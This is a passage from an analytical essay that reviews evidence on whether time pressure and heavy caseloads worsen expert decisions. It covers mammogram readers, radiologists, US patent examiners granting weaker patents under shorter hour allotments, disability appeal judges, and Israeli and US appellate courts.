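Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute this mainly to a higher decision threshold, because d′ did not fall. Readers at the start of a session recall many women who have only minimal signs of cancer. If they recall fewer of these women later in the session, they spare many healthy women further tests and miss few additional cancers.

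The readers drifted towards the default decision, which for a mammogram is not to recall. After a break, their recall rate partly returned to its earlier level, rising to about 4.7% after at least 20 minutes and to 5% after at least eight hours. The drift did no obvious harm, but only the cancer records show this, and the same pattern in a court might look like harmful decision fatigue.

It is less certain that the longest sessions do no harm. The odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five additional women since the last break, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 women, that compounds to about 8% fewer cancers detected, with an interval from about a fifth fewer to 3% more. An 8% fall would mean roughly 0.7 fewer cancers detected and about 14 fewer recalls per 1,000 women. Someone who thought missing a cancer was more than 20 times as bad as an unnecessary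 recall would then consider the late readings worse overall.

A Norwegian study of 610,104 women agrees closely with the English result on how much the cancer detection rate changes over the first 100 cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report that the rate in the Norwegian study fell by 5%, a statistically significant change, while the English model implies a fall of about 4%. The main difference is that the English interval, from an 11% fall to a 2% rise, includes the possibility of no change.

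Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that a higher threshold could also lead readers to miss more cancers in Norway, because readers there detect only about half as many per woman screened and so may start from a different threshold. (The paper gives the rates as 42 and 88 per thousand, evidently meaning 4.2 and 8.8.) They acknowledge that the countries also differ in population and screening interval. The Norwegian study also couldn't rule out that radiologists had moved difficult cases or that women at higher risk came earlier in a batch.

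The English data control for case order better because readers went through some batches forwards and others backwards, so the same women could come early for one reader and late for the other. Recalls fell as reading went on in either order. They also fell when the researchers compared only sessions of at least a given length, so longer sessions among readers with low recall rates don't explain the decline.

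However, the readers chose their own breaks, so someone who felt her attention slipping could stop before her work got worse. The results therefore support the recommendation by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues to let readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish, but they don't show that an employer could safely require them to.

### Which change does the most damage?

The table shows the estimated effect of each change on misses. The first row uses the calculation above for a reader who wrongly flags 10% of healthy bones. The last row assumes a mammogram reader catches 80% of cancers at the start of a batch, close to the 81% the screening programme caught overall.

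| Change | Misses before | Misses after | Misses multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's work, bone X-rays | 34% of fractures | 42% | 1.2 |
| A night shift instead of a normal day, bone X-rays | 31% of fractures | 40% | 1.3 |
| Double speed, CT scans | 10% of scans with a major miss | 27% | 2.7 |
| The 40th mammogram instead of the first | 20% of cancers | 21% | 1.05 |

Doubling the reading speed appears to reduce accuracy by far the most, although that estimate is also the least certain. The mammogram estimate is less precise than the size of the trial suggests, because a small percentage change in cancers detected is a larger percentage change in cancers missed. Under the same assumption, its interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.3, so the trial can't quite exclude an increase in misses as large as the one after a day's work, but its best estimate is much closer to no change.

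The trial and Krupinski's experiments don't contradict each other, because half an hour with a batch of mammograms is much less tiring than eight hours of clinical work. Krupinski's group warned, in a passage quoted by HealthLeaders, that many radiologists work longer days than the ones it studied. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton also describe an analysis of part of the trial data by time of day. Women whose mammograms were read between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. were 1.07 times as likely to be recalled as others, but the cancer detection rate did not differ significantly. Some evening readers may have started work late, so this is only indirect evidence about long days.

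Mammogram readers cut their average time by a quarter over a session without a clear loss of accuracy, while the radiologists in the speed experiment missed far more when they halved theirs. This could be because the radiologists made a larger cut, or because the mammogram readers set their own pace. Readers who set their own pace can hurry only the easy cases, but with a fixed target they may have to hurry the cases that need the most attention. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a study of 22 airport baggage screeners that seems consistent with this. It found little sign of a vigilance decrement at low or medium workloads, but did find one when the workload was high.

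None of these experiments tested several workloads to find the point where accuracy starts to fall. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, reviewed the evidence on speed and errors and concluded that it could not support meaningful limits. They added that poorly founded limits could do more harm than none.

### What test cases leave out

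Researchers fill test sets with abnormal cases because their studies would otherwise have to be enormous. Half of the X-rays in Krupinski's bone study showed a fracture. At the detection rate in the mammography trial, a reader would have to examine mammograms from more than 3,000 women to find 30 cancers. But adding abnormal cases changes the task. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that radiologists catch a smaller share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare, perhaps because they don't expect to find any. A reader who knows that every second X-ray may show a fracture has more reason to keep looking than she would in a screening clinic.

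Participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer if they miss something. This could make them less careful than they are at work, while knowing that someone will check their answers could make them more careful. Experiments could therefore overstate or understate the effect of fatigue, and their results alone can't show which. They also leave out much of what makes a working day tiring or manageable, such as phone calls, a queue of urgent scans, a colleague to consult and the freedom to set a hard case aside.

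Small test sets can also show declines that may be due to chance alone. *Take a break*, an experiment with 45 readers of three-dimensional mammograms, compared readers who took a break with readers who read all 40 cases without one. Among those without a break, median sensitivity fell from 100% in the first 20 cases to 90% in the last 20 (P = 0.09). Among those with a break, it stayed at 92.3%. These figures are weak evidence for compulsory breaks, because the group without a break started at 100% and could not improve, and both groups had the same median sensitivity of 94.7% over all 40 cases.

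Studies of airport screeners can avoid some of these problems because airports routinely add simulated threats to the images of real bags. The screeners are doing their ordinary job, most bags are harmless, and the researchers still know which images contain a simulated threat. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one such study, in which some screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes and others worked for up to an hour but could stop earlier. Both groups caught about the same share of the simulated threats.

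## Do patent examiners approve more bad applications when they have less time?

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives its examiners less time for each application whenever it promotes them. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used these promotions to study how time per case affects real decisions. They had data on more than a million decisions, compared with 120 readings in the experiment on CT scans at double speed. If examiners face a speed-accuracy trade-off, they should make more mistakes after each promotion.

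Most of those mistakes are also likely to be patents granted on things that people already knew, or that would have been obvious to an expert. US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who wants to reject it has to set out her reasons, and if she can't find any, she must grant it.

### How the office sets examiners' hours

An examiner spends an average of about 19 hours on an application, often spread over several years. In that time she reads it, searches for earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), writes to the applicant, considers the reply and often interviews the applicant's lawyer. To reject an invention as not new, she needs a single earlier document that covers it. Rejecting it as obvious takes longer, because she usually has to piece together several documents and argue that an expert would have combined them.

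The hours allotted to each application depend on the technical field and the examiner's pay grade. Each promotion cuts them by 10–15%, so an examiner at grade GS-14 gets about half as long as one at GS-7 in the same field. The patent office enforces this through a quota, which it checks every two weeks. Examiners can spend longer on one application if they make up the time on others. An examiner who works the same hours throughout her career therefore has to finish almost twice as many applications at GS-14 as at GS-7. Because her caseload rises as her time per application falls, the study can't separate the effects of the two.

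Giving examiners less time after a promotion is defensible, because they have shown that they can do the job and probably need less time. It does harm only if the cut exceeds the time they save by becoming more skilled.

### Following the same examiner through her promotions

Frakes and Wasserman collected 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. They obtained the pay grade and length of service of about 9,000 examiners through freedom-of-information requests.

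Comparing senior examiners with junior ones would be misleading, because the people who stay may differ from those who leave. Suppose a strict examiner grants 50% of applications at GS-7 and then quits, while a lenient colleague grants 70% at GS-7 and 75% at GS-14. The average grant rate is 15 percentage points higher at GS-14 (75%) than at GS-7 (60%), although the lenient examiner's own rate rose by only 5 points.

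The researchers therefore gave each examiner a separate baseline, so that the estimates came from changes within each person's career. Their models also allowed for differences between calendar years, and some versions allowed for years of experience, changes in each technology over time and features of the application. An earlier study by Lemley and Sampat, which compared different examiners, found that grant rates rose steadily with experience. When Frakes and Wasserman instead followed individuals and held their grade constant, grant rates rose by about 7 percentage points in the first few years and had returned to their starting level after 14 years.

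The comparison also depends on examiners receiving similar applications before and after a promotion. Former supervisors told the researchers that they assigned applications within a group of 8 to 15 examiners without judging the applications' merit, usually at random and sometimes according to who had a backlog. In a 2014 version of the study, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether promoted examiners received more applications from large companies. They found no change from GS-11 upwards, but a small increase between GS-9 and GS-11.

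The table shows the hours for one of the simplest fields and one of the most complex, and how far examiners' grant rates rose above their own rates at GS-7. "Partial authority" is a promotion within GS-13 that lets examiners sign some decisions by themselves.

| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate, no control for experience | Rise in grant rate, experience controlled |
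|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Examiners granted 68% of all applications, so even the smaller figure for GS-14 is a substantial change. The GS-14 figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 12.5 points and averages 1.7 points for each of the six cuts in hours.

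The smaller estimate better measures the effect of time, because the larger one also includes the effect of what examiners learn as they gain experience. People often cite the larger one. *Comments on Examination Time Goals* (2017), which the two researchers sent to the Patent Office, reports a rise of about 19 points "controlling for changes in years of experience", but their own table gives 10.3 points with that control.

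### Less searching, and fewer rejections that need it

If examiners grant more because they are short of time, they should be cutting back on the most time-consuming work, such as searching for prior art. One sign of how much an examiner searched is the share of the prior art listed on a patent that she, rather than the applicant, supplied. Examiners supplied 55% on average. In slides for a later article, *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman report that this share was 5.1 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. However, the measure covers only applications that became patents, and promoted examiners grant applications they would once have rejected, which may also explain some of the difference.

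In the 2014 version, obviousness made up a falling share of rejections as examiners rose through the grades. From GS-12 upwards, they also rejected slightly fewer applications as not new. But rejections that need no search of the prior art, such as those for a poor description of the invention, became more common after GS-9. Examiners seem to have kept rejecting applications on grounds they could establish quickly. If they had simply become more lenient, they would probably have made fewer rejections of every kind.

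### Were the extra patents weaker?

A higher grant rate doesn't show that examiners made more mistakes, because junior examiners may have been rejecting good applications. The researchers therefore used the decisions of the European and Japanese patent offices as a reference standard, since many companies apply for the same patent in several countries. Both offices have similar requirements to the American one but spend more on each application. If the extra American patents are weak, those offices should refuse more of them.

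Examiners approved more bad applications when they had less time. Among inventions with a US patent whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, the foreign allowance rate was 7.0 percentage points lower for patents an examiner granted at GS-14, where she had less time per application, than for those she granted at GS-7. As a rough illustration, suppose she grants 60 of 100 applications at GS-7 and the foreign offices would allow half of those, or 30. If she grants 70 at GS-14 and they would allow 43% of those, the number allowed is still 30, so the foreign offices would refuse all ten extra patents.

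That is probably too pessimistic. The 7-point estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, and if the true fall were 3 points, the foreign offices would allow about three of the ten. The calculation also assumes that grant rates rise as much for inventions that companies patent abroad as for other inventions. But it is hard to get a result in which most of the extra patents were as sound as the rest.

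Both foreign offices allowed only 44% of the US patents in this comparison, but foreign decisions can't show how many American patents are invalid, because applicants can also fail abroad for other reasons, such as giving up on a product. These reasons matter less when comparing examiner grades, unless they are also more common when the American examiner is more senior.

Since the comparison covers only applications that examiners granted, it can't measure false alarms. According to a review of the later work in Jotwell, where law professors discuss new scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal against rejections by examiners who were short of time. But in another study by the same researchers, also mentioned in the review, examiners near a deadline often made hasty, poor-quality rejections. Applicants can answer these and still get a patent, so the usual result is delay. Time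 pressure therefore doesn't always push examiners straight to the default, even if it does on balance.

### Was it the shorter hours or the promotion?

Examiners who are promoted get less time for each application, but they also have more experience, earn more and eventually work with less supervision. Any of these other changes could lead them to grant more patents.

Experience is the easiest explanation to test, because examiners often remain at one grade for years while their allotted time stays the same. If experience made them more lenient, their grant rates should keep climbing during those years. Frakes and Wasserman found instead that grant rates jumped at promotion and eventually fell. After five or six years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was about 2 percentage points lower than on arrival, and after nine years or more it was 8 points lower. The researchers suggest that examiners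 get better at putting together rejections until the next promotion leaves them less time to do so.

This argument is strongest for the upper grades. At GS-7, promotion and early experience are almost impossible to separate because only 16% of examiners stay there for more than a year. At the middle grades, the examiners who stay longest are those the office was slow to promote. The model also cannot easily separate experience from office-wide changes, since every examiner gains one year of experience per calendar year. A steady trend of either kind could distort the decline within a grade, but it would not produce a jump at each promotion.

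Higher pay is also unlikely to explain the rise in grant rates. Examiners at GS-14 get regular raises without a cut in the time allotted per application, and their grant rates do not go up with these raises.

Supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners need a senior colleague to approve their decisions until they gain signing authority, which is partial within GS-13 and full at GS-14. Changes in formal supervision therefore can't explain the increases at earlier promotions, which account for 6.6 of the 10.3 points, but they could explain some of the remaining 3.7 points. A supervisor may also check a GS-12 examiner less closely than a beginner, even though the same rules apply to both.

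Examiners might also be especially careful while they hope for a promotion and relax once they have it. Giving each examiner her own baseline accounts for a lasting tendency to be strict or lenient, but not for a change in attitude that coincides with the promotion. Studying that change required the exact date of each promotion, and the 2017 study had only the year.

### Drug patents before and after a promotion

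*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020, revised 2022) uses exact dates to study patents on approved drugs. A company usually patents a drug's active ingredient first and later applies for "secondary" patents on features such as the dose or how patients take it. Examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly and have fairly clear rules for judging it. Judging whether a slow-release version of a known drug is obvious takes longer, so a cut in hours should do more harm to the review of secondary patents.

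Frakes and Wasserman compared patents from the year before each promotion with patents from the year after. The European office's allowance rate for the secondary patents fell by 9.7 percentage points after a promotion, from an average of about 86%. For active ingredients it fell by 2.3 points, which could be chance. The difference between the two declines was statistically significant. If examiners had merely relaxed after their promotion, they should have become less careful with both kinds of patent, though perhaps with less effect on the simpler kind.

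The timing is more puzzling. The European allowance rate was steady before the promotion, dropped as soon as it took place, and stayed low for several quarters. By the end of the year it had returned to its earlier level, although the examiner's hours were still shorter. If every promotion had permanently lowered the rate by 9.7 points, it would have fallen by 29 points between GS-11 and GS-14, but the researchers' separate estimate for that range is about 10.

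Frakes and Wasserman interpret the recovery as further learning, which would mean that examiners would have done even better with their old hours. It could also mean that examiners need some months to adapt to a faster pace, or that they relax for a while after being promoted. A lack of time does not neatly explain the immediate drop either. The office takes months or years to process an application, so examiners must have done much of the work on the first patents granted after a promotion while they still had the old allowance. Frakes and Wasserman had warned in their comments to the Patent Office that a sudden change might be hard to detect for this reason.

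The paper gives evidence against the idea that examiners simply relaxed after promotion. Examiners whose patents did better in Europe were not promoted noticeably faster, so examiners had little to gain from being extra careful before promotion. The effect of promotion was also weaker when the European office had acted first and the American examiner could have saved time by using its search results.

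The most useful test comes from February 2010, when the office gave every examiner, promoted or not, two more hours per application. The European allowance rate then rose for secondary drug patents but did not change for active ingredients. This result makes it more likely that hours matter in themselves. But the office also changed how examiners earn credits in 2010, and because everyone got the extra hours at once, no group kept the old hours for comparison.

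There is good evidence that having less time leads examiners to grant more weak patents, and it is better than most of the evidence on decision fatigue. The size and duration of the effect are less certain.

### What would doubling the time cost and save?

Even if more time prevents bad patents, it may not be worth the money. The legal scholar Mark Lemley argued in 2001 that the patent office is "rationally ignorant". Because few patents ever lead to a licence or a lawsuit, he thought it cheaper to have courts examine those few closely than to have the office do so for every application. In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, Frakes and Wasserman replaced several quantities he had guessed with estimates and reached the opposite conclusion.

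Doubling the time examiners spend on about 430,000 applications a year would take 7.7 million more hours and cost $660 million. The largest saving would come from fewer lawsuits. Applications that examiners handled at GS-14 led to 1.78 times as many lawsuits as those the same examiners handled at GS-7, when they had about twice as long for each application. Reversing that increase would prevent 44% of the lawsuits. Since lawsuits come years later, the researchers discounted the savings to their present value at two different rates.

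| Yearly savings from doubling examination time | At a 3% discount rate | At 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer lawsuits | $491 million | $402 million |
| Fewer challenges at the Patent Office's own tribunal | $112 million | $100 million |
| Lower legal fees for applicants | $301 million | $301 million |
| Total | $904 million | $803 million |

The total exceeds the cost at both rates, but only because of the third row. Without it, the savings would be $603 million or $502 million. That row uses an estimate, again from comparing grades, that examiners with more time would send applicants 0.56 fewer letters per application. The saving on lawsuits is also uncertain: before discounting, the main estimate is $572 million, but it could be between $332 million and $882 million depending on how early the lawsuits end.

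The Jotwell review gives a forecast that doubling the time would prevent about 80,000 patents a year, which also looks high. That is 18.6% of applications, the same as the 2017 estimate that doesn't control for experience. Controlling for experience would reduce the forecast to about 44,000. The reviewer wonders whether the office could hire enough examiners of similar quality, and whether $660 million is too little, given that the office already spends nearly $3 billion a year on patents. But the calculation leaves out the higher prices and blocked research that invalid patents can cause, and counting these would make extra time more worthwhile.

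In IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), Gene Quinn objected that weakening American patents would push lawsuits and investment to Germany and China, so companies would not get the expected savings. That could reduce the proposal's benefit, but he doesn't estimate how many lawsuits would move.

Written Description (2014), a blog that discussed an early version of the research, suggested also considering clearer legal rules, which examiners could apply faster. A writer at Patently-O (2025) found that the share of litigated patents that proved invalid for being obvious or not new had risen to 39% this decade. He still opposed spending more time on most applications, for much the same reason as Lemley. His figure can't settle the matter, because litigated patents aren't typical of all patents.

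Lemley's argument is weaker where lawsuits are common. In the 2020 study, 39% of the secondary drug patents issued before 2015 had led to at least one lawsuit. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that giving examiners 50% more time for all 23,418 secondary drug applications a year would cost about $20 million and save $32 million on lawsuits. The interval for the savings is $4 million to $47 million, so savings on lawsuits alone might not cover the cost.

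Cheaper drugs could matter far more. The researchers calculated that one year of more careful examination would let generic versions of an average new drug enter the market 52 days earlier, which would benefit consumers by $3.9 billion. Most of that is money that drug companies would lose. The net gain, which comes from people buying more of the drugs, is about $90 million. Companies that expect lower profits might also develop fewer new drugs. That year's change could lead to between 0.15 and 1.1 fewer, depending on how strongly companies respond.

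The office could also redistribute the hours it already pays for. Frakes and Wasserman suggested giving junior examiners less time and senior ones more, or phasing in each cut in time over a year. They also urged the office to run controlled experiments before fully changing its policy. The office does try out new procedures, but the Jotwell reviewer points out that it has tended to let applicants volunteer without choosing among them at random, which makes the results hard to interpret.

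## Do benefits and claims decisions suffer when caseloads rise?

Shumway and Wilson (2022), in *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, studied the judges who hear appeals over American disability benefits. When one of these judges retired, the remaining judges decided about 5% more cases for six months, and the share they decided in the claimant's favour fell by 1%. This small change is in the opposite direction to the one seen among patent examiners, who grant more patents when they have less time, partly because a rejection takes more work. The disability judges also have to write more when they refuse a claim, and the head of their union has said that excessive targets push them towards approval.

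Claimants qualify for disability benefits if a medical condition prevents them from doing any substantial work and will last at least a year or end in death. A state examiner makes the initial decision, as Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2023) explain in *Social Security Disability Reform and Implications for Employment*. Claimants who lose can ask for a decision by a second examiner, and then for a hearing before an administrative law judge employed by the Social Security Administration (SSA). If the judge also refuses, they can appeal to the agency's Appeals Council and then to the federal courts. The government does not appeal when claimants win. According to Warshawsky and Marchand (2015), in *Reforming the System of Review by Administrative Law Judges in Disability Insurance*, almost 1,400 judges handled about 700,000 cases a year, and an award was worth about $300,000 over a claimant's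 lifetime, including health care.

### When a colleague retires

Comparing busy periods with quiet ones could easily mislead us about how caseloads affect decisions, because high unemployment changes the kinds of claims people make as well as the number. A judge's retirement raises the caseload of the remaining judges without changing who applies. Many of the people waiting for a hearing applied long before the judge left, and hearing offices normally take cases in the order they arrive, so the remaining judges can't pick the easy ones. Shumway and Wilson used features of the appeal process like these to hold the mix of cases fixed while caseloads rose.

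For a single judge, the effect is small. Suppose she decides 50 cases a month and approves 65% of them. Over six months, a 5% increase takes her from 300 cases to 315. At her old approval rate, she would approve about 205 of the 315. If that rate falls by 1%, she approves about 203. But across all the retirements in their data, Shumway and Wilson estimate that 16,600 claimants missed out on benefits they would otherwise have received at that stage. Some of them may have won later, on appeal or with a new application.

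As with parole, the lower approval rate doesn't show that the judges decided worse, because they may only have become stricter.

As well as adding work, a retirement removes a colleague who may have influenced the other judges' decisions. If older judges are more lenient and their colleagues follow their example, approvals would fall after a retirement even if the office replaced the judge immediately. To separate the two effects, researchers could check whether approvals recover once caseloads return to normal, since the retired colleague will still be absent.

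### Judges who decide more cases approve more of them

The average disability judge decided 114 cases in 1969, 288 in 1976 and 594 in 2012, according to testimony to Congress in InsuranceNewsNet's *House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Social Security Hearing*. In 2007 the SSA told judges that it expected them to decide 500–700 a year. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021), an audit for Congress, reports that the agency did not document how it had arrived at those numbers and had not formally reviewed them since. A judge who works 1,800 hours a year and decides 600 cases has an average of three hours for each. The average file has about 600 pages, according to testimony reported by Fox News.

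Randall Frye, then president of the judges' union, said that an approval might take three pages and a denial 15 or 20, so when goals are too high "the easy way out is to pay the case" (Press Herald). The union sued the agency over its targets. But Frye also said he had never approved a claim to save time and couldn't name a judge who had, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Michael Astrue, who had recently left as head of the agency, said in an interview quoted by Legal News (2013) that the union was trying to protect its members from accountability.

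Several findings seem to support Frye's account. Warshawsky and Marchand found that judges who decided more cases in a year approved a larger share of them. They also cite an analysis of about 1,500 judges between 2010 and 2012 with the same result. In a 2012 internal memo, the SSA concluded that the quality of approvals tends to fall as a judge's output rises. A committee of the House of Representatives later recommended a limit of 600 cases a year. In its own research, the agency had found lower quality above 617 cases a year.

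All of these studies compare judges who decide many cases with judges who decide few. Output differs from caseload because it depends partly on how a judge decides. Suppose an approval takes two hours, a denial takes four, and two judges each work 1,800 hours a year. A judge who approves half her cases averages three hours per case and finishes 600. One who approves 90% averages 2.2 hours and finishes 818. The more lenient judge decides about a third more cases, although neither is under more pressure.

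Some judges are also careless whatever their caseload. Warshawsky and Marchand describe one in Pennsylvania who awarded benefits without a hearing in 7,000 cases. A judge who barely reads the files will decide many cases badly, but giving him fewer might not make him read them. Lenient judges also tend to take on more cases. In 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* described a judge who approved nearly every claim and, as Hoynes and colleagues note, bypassed the normal order to take a disproportionate number of cases from one lawyer. His leniency therefore can't be attributed to a caseload imposed on him.

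Targets could strengthen the correlation too. If managers praise judges for closing cases, and approvals are quicker, lenient judges will look like the best performers. At the hearing Fox News reported, one witness was asked whether she had been told that only output mattered, and she replied, "Repeatedly." Frye suggested that judges might respond to such pressure by approving more claims. The judges in Shumway and Wilson's study approved fewer when their caseloads rose, but a five per cent increase may be too small to prompt the response Frye described.

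A limit on output could improve decisions even if a heavy caseload doesn't make a judge's decisions worse, because it reduces the share of cases that careless judges decide. Astrue set a limit of 1,000 cases per judge per year, which the agency later lowered to about 800. But the figure of 617 doesn't show that an ordinary judge's decisions get worse after her 617th case of the year, so it is a poor basis for setting anyone's workload.

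### Were the high-approval judges wrong?

Warshawsky and Marchand conclude that judges with high approval rates make worse decisions than judges with low ones. They reason that these judges decide more cases, and that the quality of approvals falls as output rises. That doesn't follow unless both relationships are strong. For example, if approval rate correlates with output at 0.5, and output correlates with poor quality at 0.5, the correlation between approval rate and poor quality could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

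Warshawsky and Marchand's best-known figure is that unwarranted awards between 2005 and 2014 will cost taxpayers $72 billion. At $300,000 each, that is about 240,000 awards, after subtracting the opposite errors of very strict judges. But nobody checked those awards. Warshawsky and Marchand presumed that a judge's decisions were wrong if she approved more than 80% or fewer than 20% of cases, or if her rate was more than two standard deviations from the average. Almost a third of judges were above 80% in 2009. Because Warshawsky and Marchand assumed that these judges were wrong, their estimate isn't evidence that they were.

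They were also troubled that judges with high approval rates varied less from year to year than other judges. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a judge who approves 97% of claims has little room to go higher, while one who approves 60% can move far in either direction.

A review by the agency's inspector general is more useful because it randomly sampled 1,022 decisions, including both approvals and denials. Reviewers were 40% more likely to disagree with an approval than with a denial. This suggests that too many awards were weak, though a three-page award also gives a reviewer fewer reasons to agree with than a 15-page denial. The review doesn't show whether judges made more of these mistakes when they were busy.

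### Training and new judges mattered more

Judges approved 69% of appeals in 2008, and the rate then fell by 22 percentage points. Hoynes and colleagues attribute 28–36% of the fall, or about 6 to 8 points, to changes the SSA made to improve the quality and consistency of decisions. That is roughly ten times the effect of the retirements in Shumway and Wilson's study, which lowered approvals by about 0.65 points if the starting rate was 65%.

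Most judges received the agency's new training at summer meetings between 2011 and 2013, while those hired from the summer of 2010 onwards received it when they started. Because judges were trained at different times, Hoynes and colleagues could compare those who had been trained with those who hadn't yet. The agency also examined an average of 99 past cases from each judge whose decisions it considered unusual, and in 2011 it introduced software that let judges compare their decisions with those of others.

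New judges replaced many older ones during the same period. Hiring had almost stopped between 1999 and 2007, and by the end of 2008 just over half of all judges were eligible to retire. NBER's *Appellate Judges and the Declining Rate of SSDI Approvals*, a summary of the same research, attributes about a third of the decline to this turnover and the new training combined. The Center for Retirement Research's *A major factor behind the drop in disability rolls* also attributes much of the drop in the number of people on benefits to retraining.

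Simple comparisons could mislead about how caseloads affect judges' decisions, because they don't account for changes in training, staff and public scrutiny, or for differences in how judges work. Nationally, judges decided about 520,000 cases in 2009 and 640,000 in 2013, while their average approval rate fell from 70.5% to 55%. These totals alone might suggest that heavy caseloads make judges much stricter, but comparing one judge with another suggests that heavy caseloads make them more lenient.

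A 5% increase in caseload is also a small test. If the effect grew in proportion, a 50% increase would reduce approvals by about 10%, or 6 to 7 percentage points, which is similar to the effect of the reforms, but nobody knows whether it would. Judges can probably absorb a few extra cases by working late, but not 50% more.

Hoynes and colleagues also found that, among borderline claimants, an award reduced the share working four years later by 22 percentage points and the share earning above the agency's limit for "substantial" work by 14 points. So if judges had refused 100 more of these claimants, about 14 more would have earned above the limit. This suggests that some awards went to people who could have supported themselves, but that most borderline claimants wouldn't have earned that much either way. The results don't show which awards were correct, because a person who is able to work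 may not find a job.

### Israeli judges with fewer cases

Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, used a 2012 pilot of evening hearings in Israeli courts to study how judges respond to a lighter caseload. The courts appointed six extra officials, called senior registrars, in two of the country's six court districts, and the number of new civil cases per judge there fell by 12% and 16%. The authorities chose the two districts because their main courthouses were in convenient city-centre locations, not because of how their judges were performing. Since the pilot was officially about evening hearings, judges had no reason to work harder to prove that they needed more staff.

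Engel and Weinshall drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims, most of them filed and resolved either well before or well after the change. Small claims are disputes over at most 33,500 shekels, usually without lawyers, and the courts assign them to judges at random. The researchers left out the cases that the new registrars decided.

| | Two districts with lighter caseloads, 2011 | 2014 | Other four districts, 2011 | 2014 |
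|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the case on its merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Summary judgment | 16% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Settlement | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Average length of the judgment, in pages | 1.42 | 2.48 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
| Plaintiff won everything | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

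Judges with fewer cases seem to have put more work into each one, and plaintiffs benefited. New appointments don't explain the change, because the effect on complete victories was even larger, 37 percentage points, among judges who had been in the same district in both years. But the increase in witnesses was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for differences between cases, nor was the fall in settlements after they allowed for similarities among judges in the same district.

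The changes are surprisingly large for such a modest reduction in caseload. A judge with 14% fewer cases has about 16% more time for each, yet the average judgment became 75% longer and the share of cases decided on the merits doubled. Judges may have spent most of the time they gained on small claims, but Engel and Weinshall think it highly implausible that they neglected bigger cases to do so. Something else may also have changed in those two districts. For example, if a senior judge in one of them had told colleagues to write fuller rulings, the results would look much the same. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size.

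Plaintiffs were more likely to win everything, but not significantly more likely to win at least something. This may be because busy judges prefer outcomes in the middle, which give both sides less reason to appeal. With more time, judges may be willing to rule entirely for one side. But this can't fully explain the result, because defendants should then have won outright more often too.

### Why claimants might lose when judges are busy

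In both the American and Israeli results, people who ask for money do worse when judges have more cases. That is odd for the disability judges, who have to write much more when they refuse a claim. Perhaps the length of the written decision is a poor guide to which outcome takes more effort overall.

An Israeli plaintiff has to prove the claim, so a judge who hears fewer witnesses is less likely to find enough support for it. American disability judges are supposed to help gather the evidence on both sides, even if the claimant has a lawyer. Frye told reporters that judges under pressure weren't reading everything or developing cases properly. If a judge doesn't ask for a missing hospital record, a deserving claimant may have nothing to show how ill he is. Skipping that work would lead to more refusals, even though each refusal takes longer to write. This would explain the fall in approvals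 after a retirement even if judges weren't deliberately stricter.

Engel and Weinshall also suggest that judges who are unsure prefer to leave things as they are, which in a civil case means dismissing the claim. They cite evidence from criminal courts that federal judges with heavy caseloads go below the recommended sentence less often. However, a study of Pennsylvania courts found no significant connection between caseload and sentencing.

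### Appeals courts flooded with immigration cases

The easiest outcome for an appeals court is usually to uphold the lower court's decision. In a 2011 article, the legal scholar Huang used a surge in immigration cases after 2001 to test whether overloaded judges do this more often. Tens of thousands of immigration appeals reached the federal courts, with much of the increase in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the Ninth Circuit in the West. The same judges also heard unrelated civil appeals, and Huang found suggestive evidence that they overturned fewer civil decisions after the surge began.

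Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, reexamined Huang's data and found the same pattern in the Second Circuit. Civil reversals there dropped in the late 1990s, when five of the court's 13 seats were empty, and recovered as new judges arrived. A second episode makes coincidence less likely. But this comparison uses the number of reversals per quarter, which would fall if the court decided fewer civil appeals while it was short of judges, even if the judges were just as willing to overturn decisions. Huang's finding about the reversal rate is better evidence.

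When Howell repeated the analysis with CourtListener, a large public database of court opinions, the number of civil reversals stayed flat. He attributes this to the database's coverage, which includes nearly all the opinions that set a precedent but far fewer of the others. This explanation is reasonable because the original data cover both kinds.

He also studied the opposite change, testing whether state appeals courts overturned more decisions after legislatures gave them additional judges. He used more than 700,000 opinions from 24 courts between 1970 and 2024. Each additional judge was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the reversal rate, from a baseline of 27%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to 1.31. (The 0.5 figure is from the paper's text, but its results table gives 0.3.) For a court that gains six judges, the interval runs from a fall of about 2 points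 to a rise of about 8.

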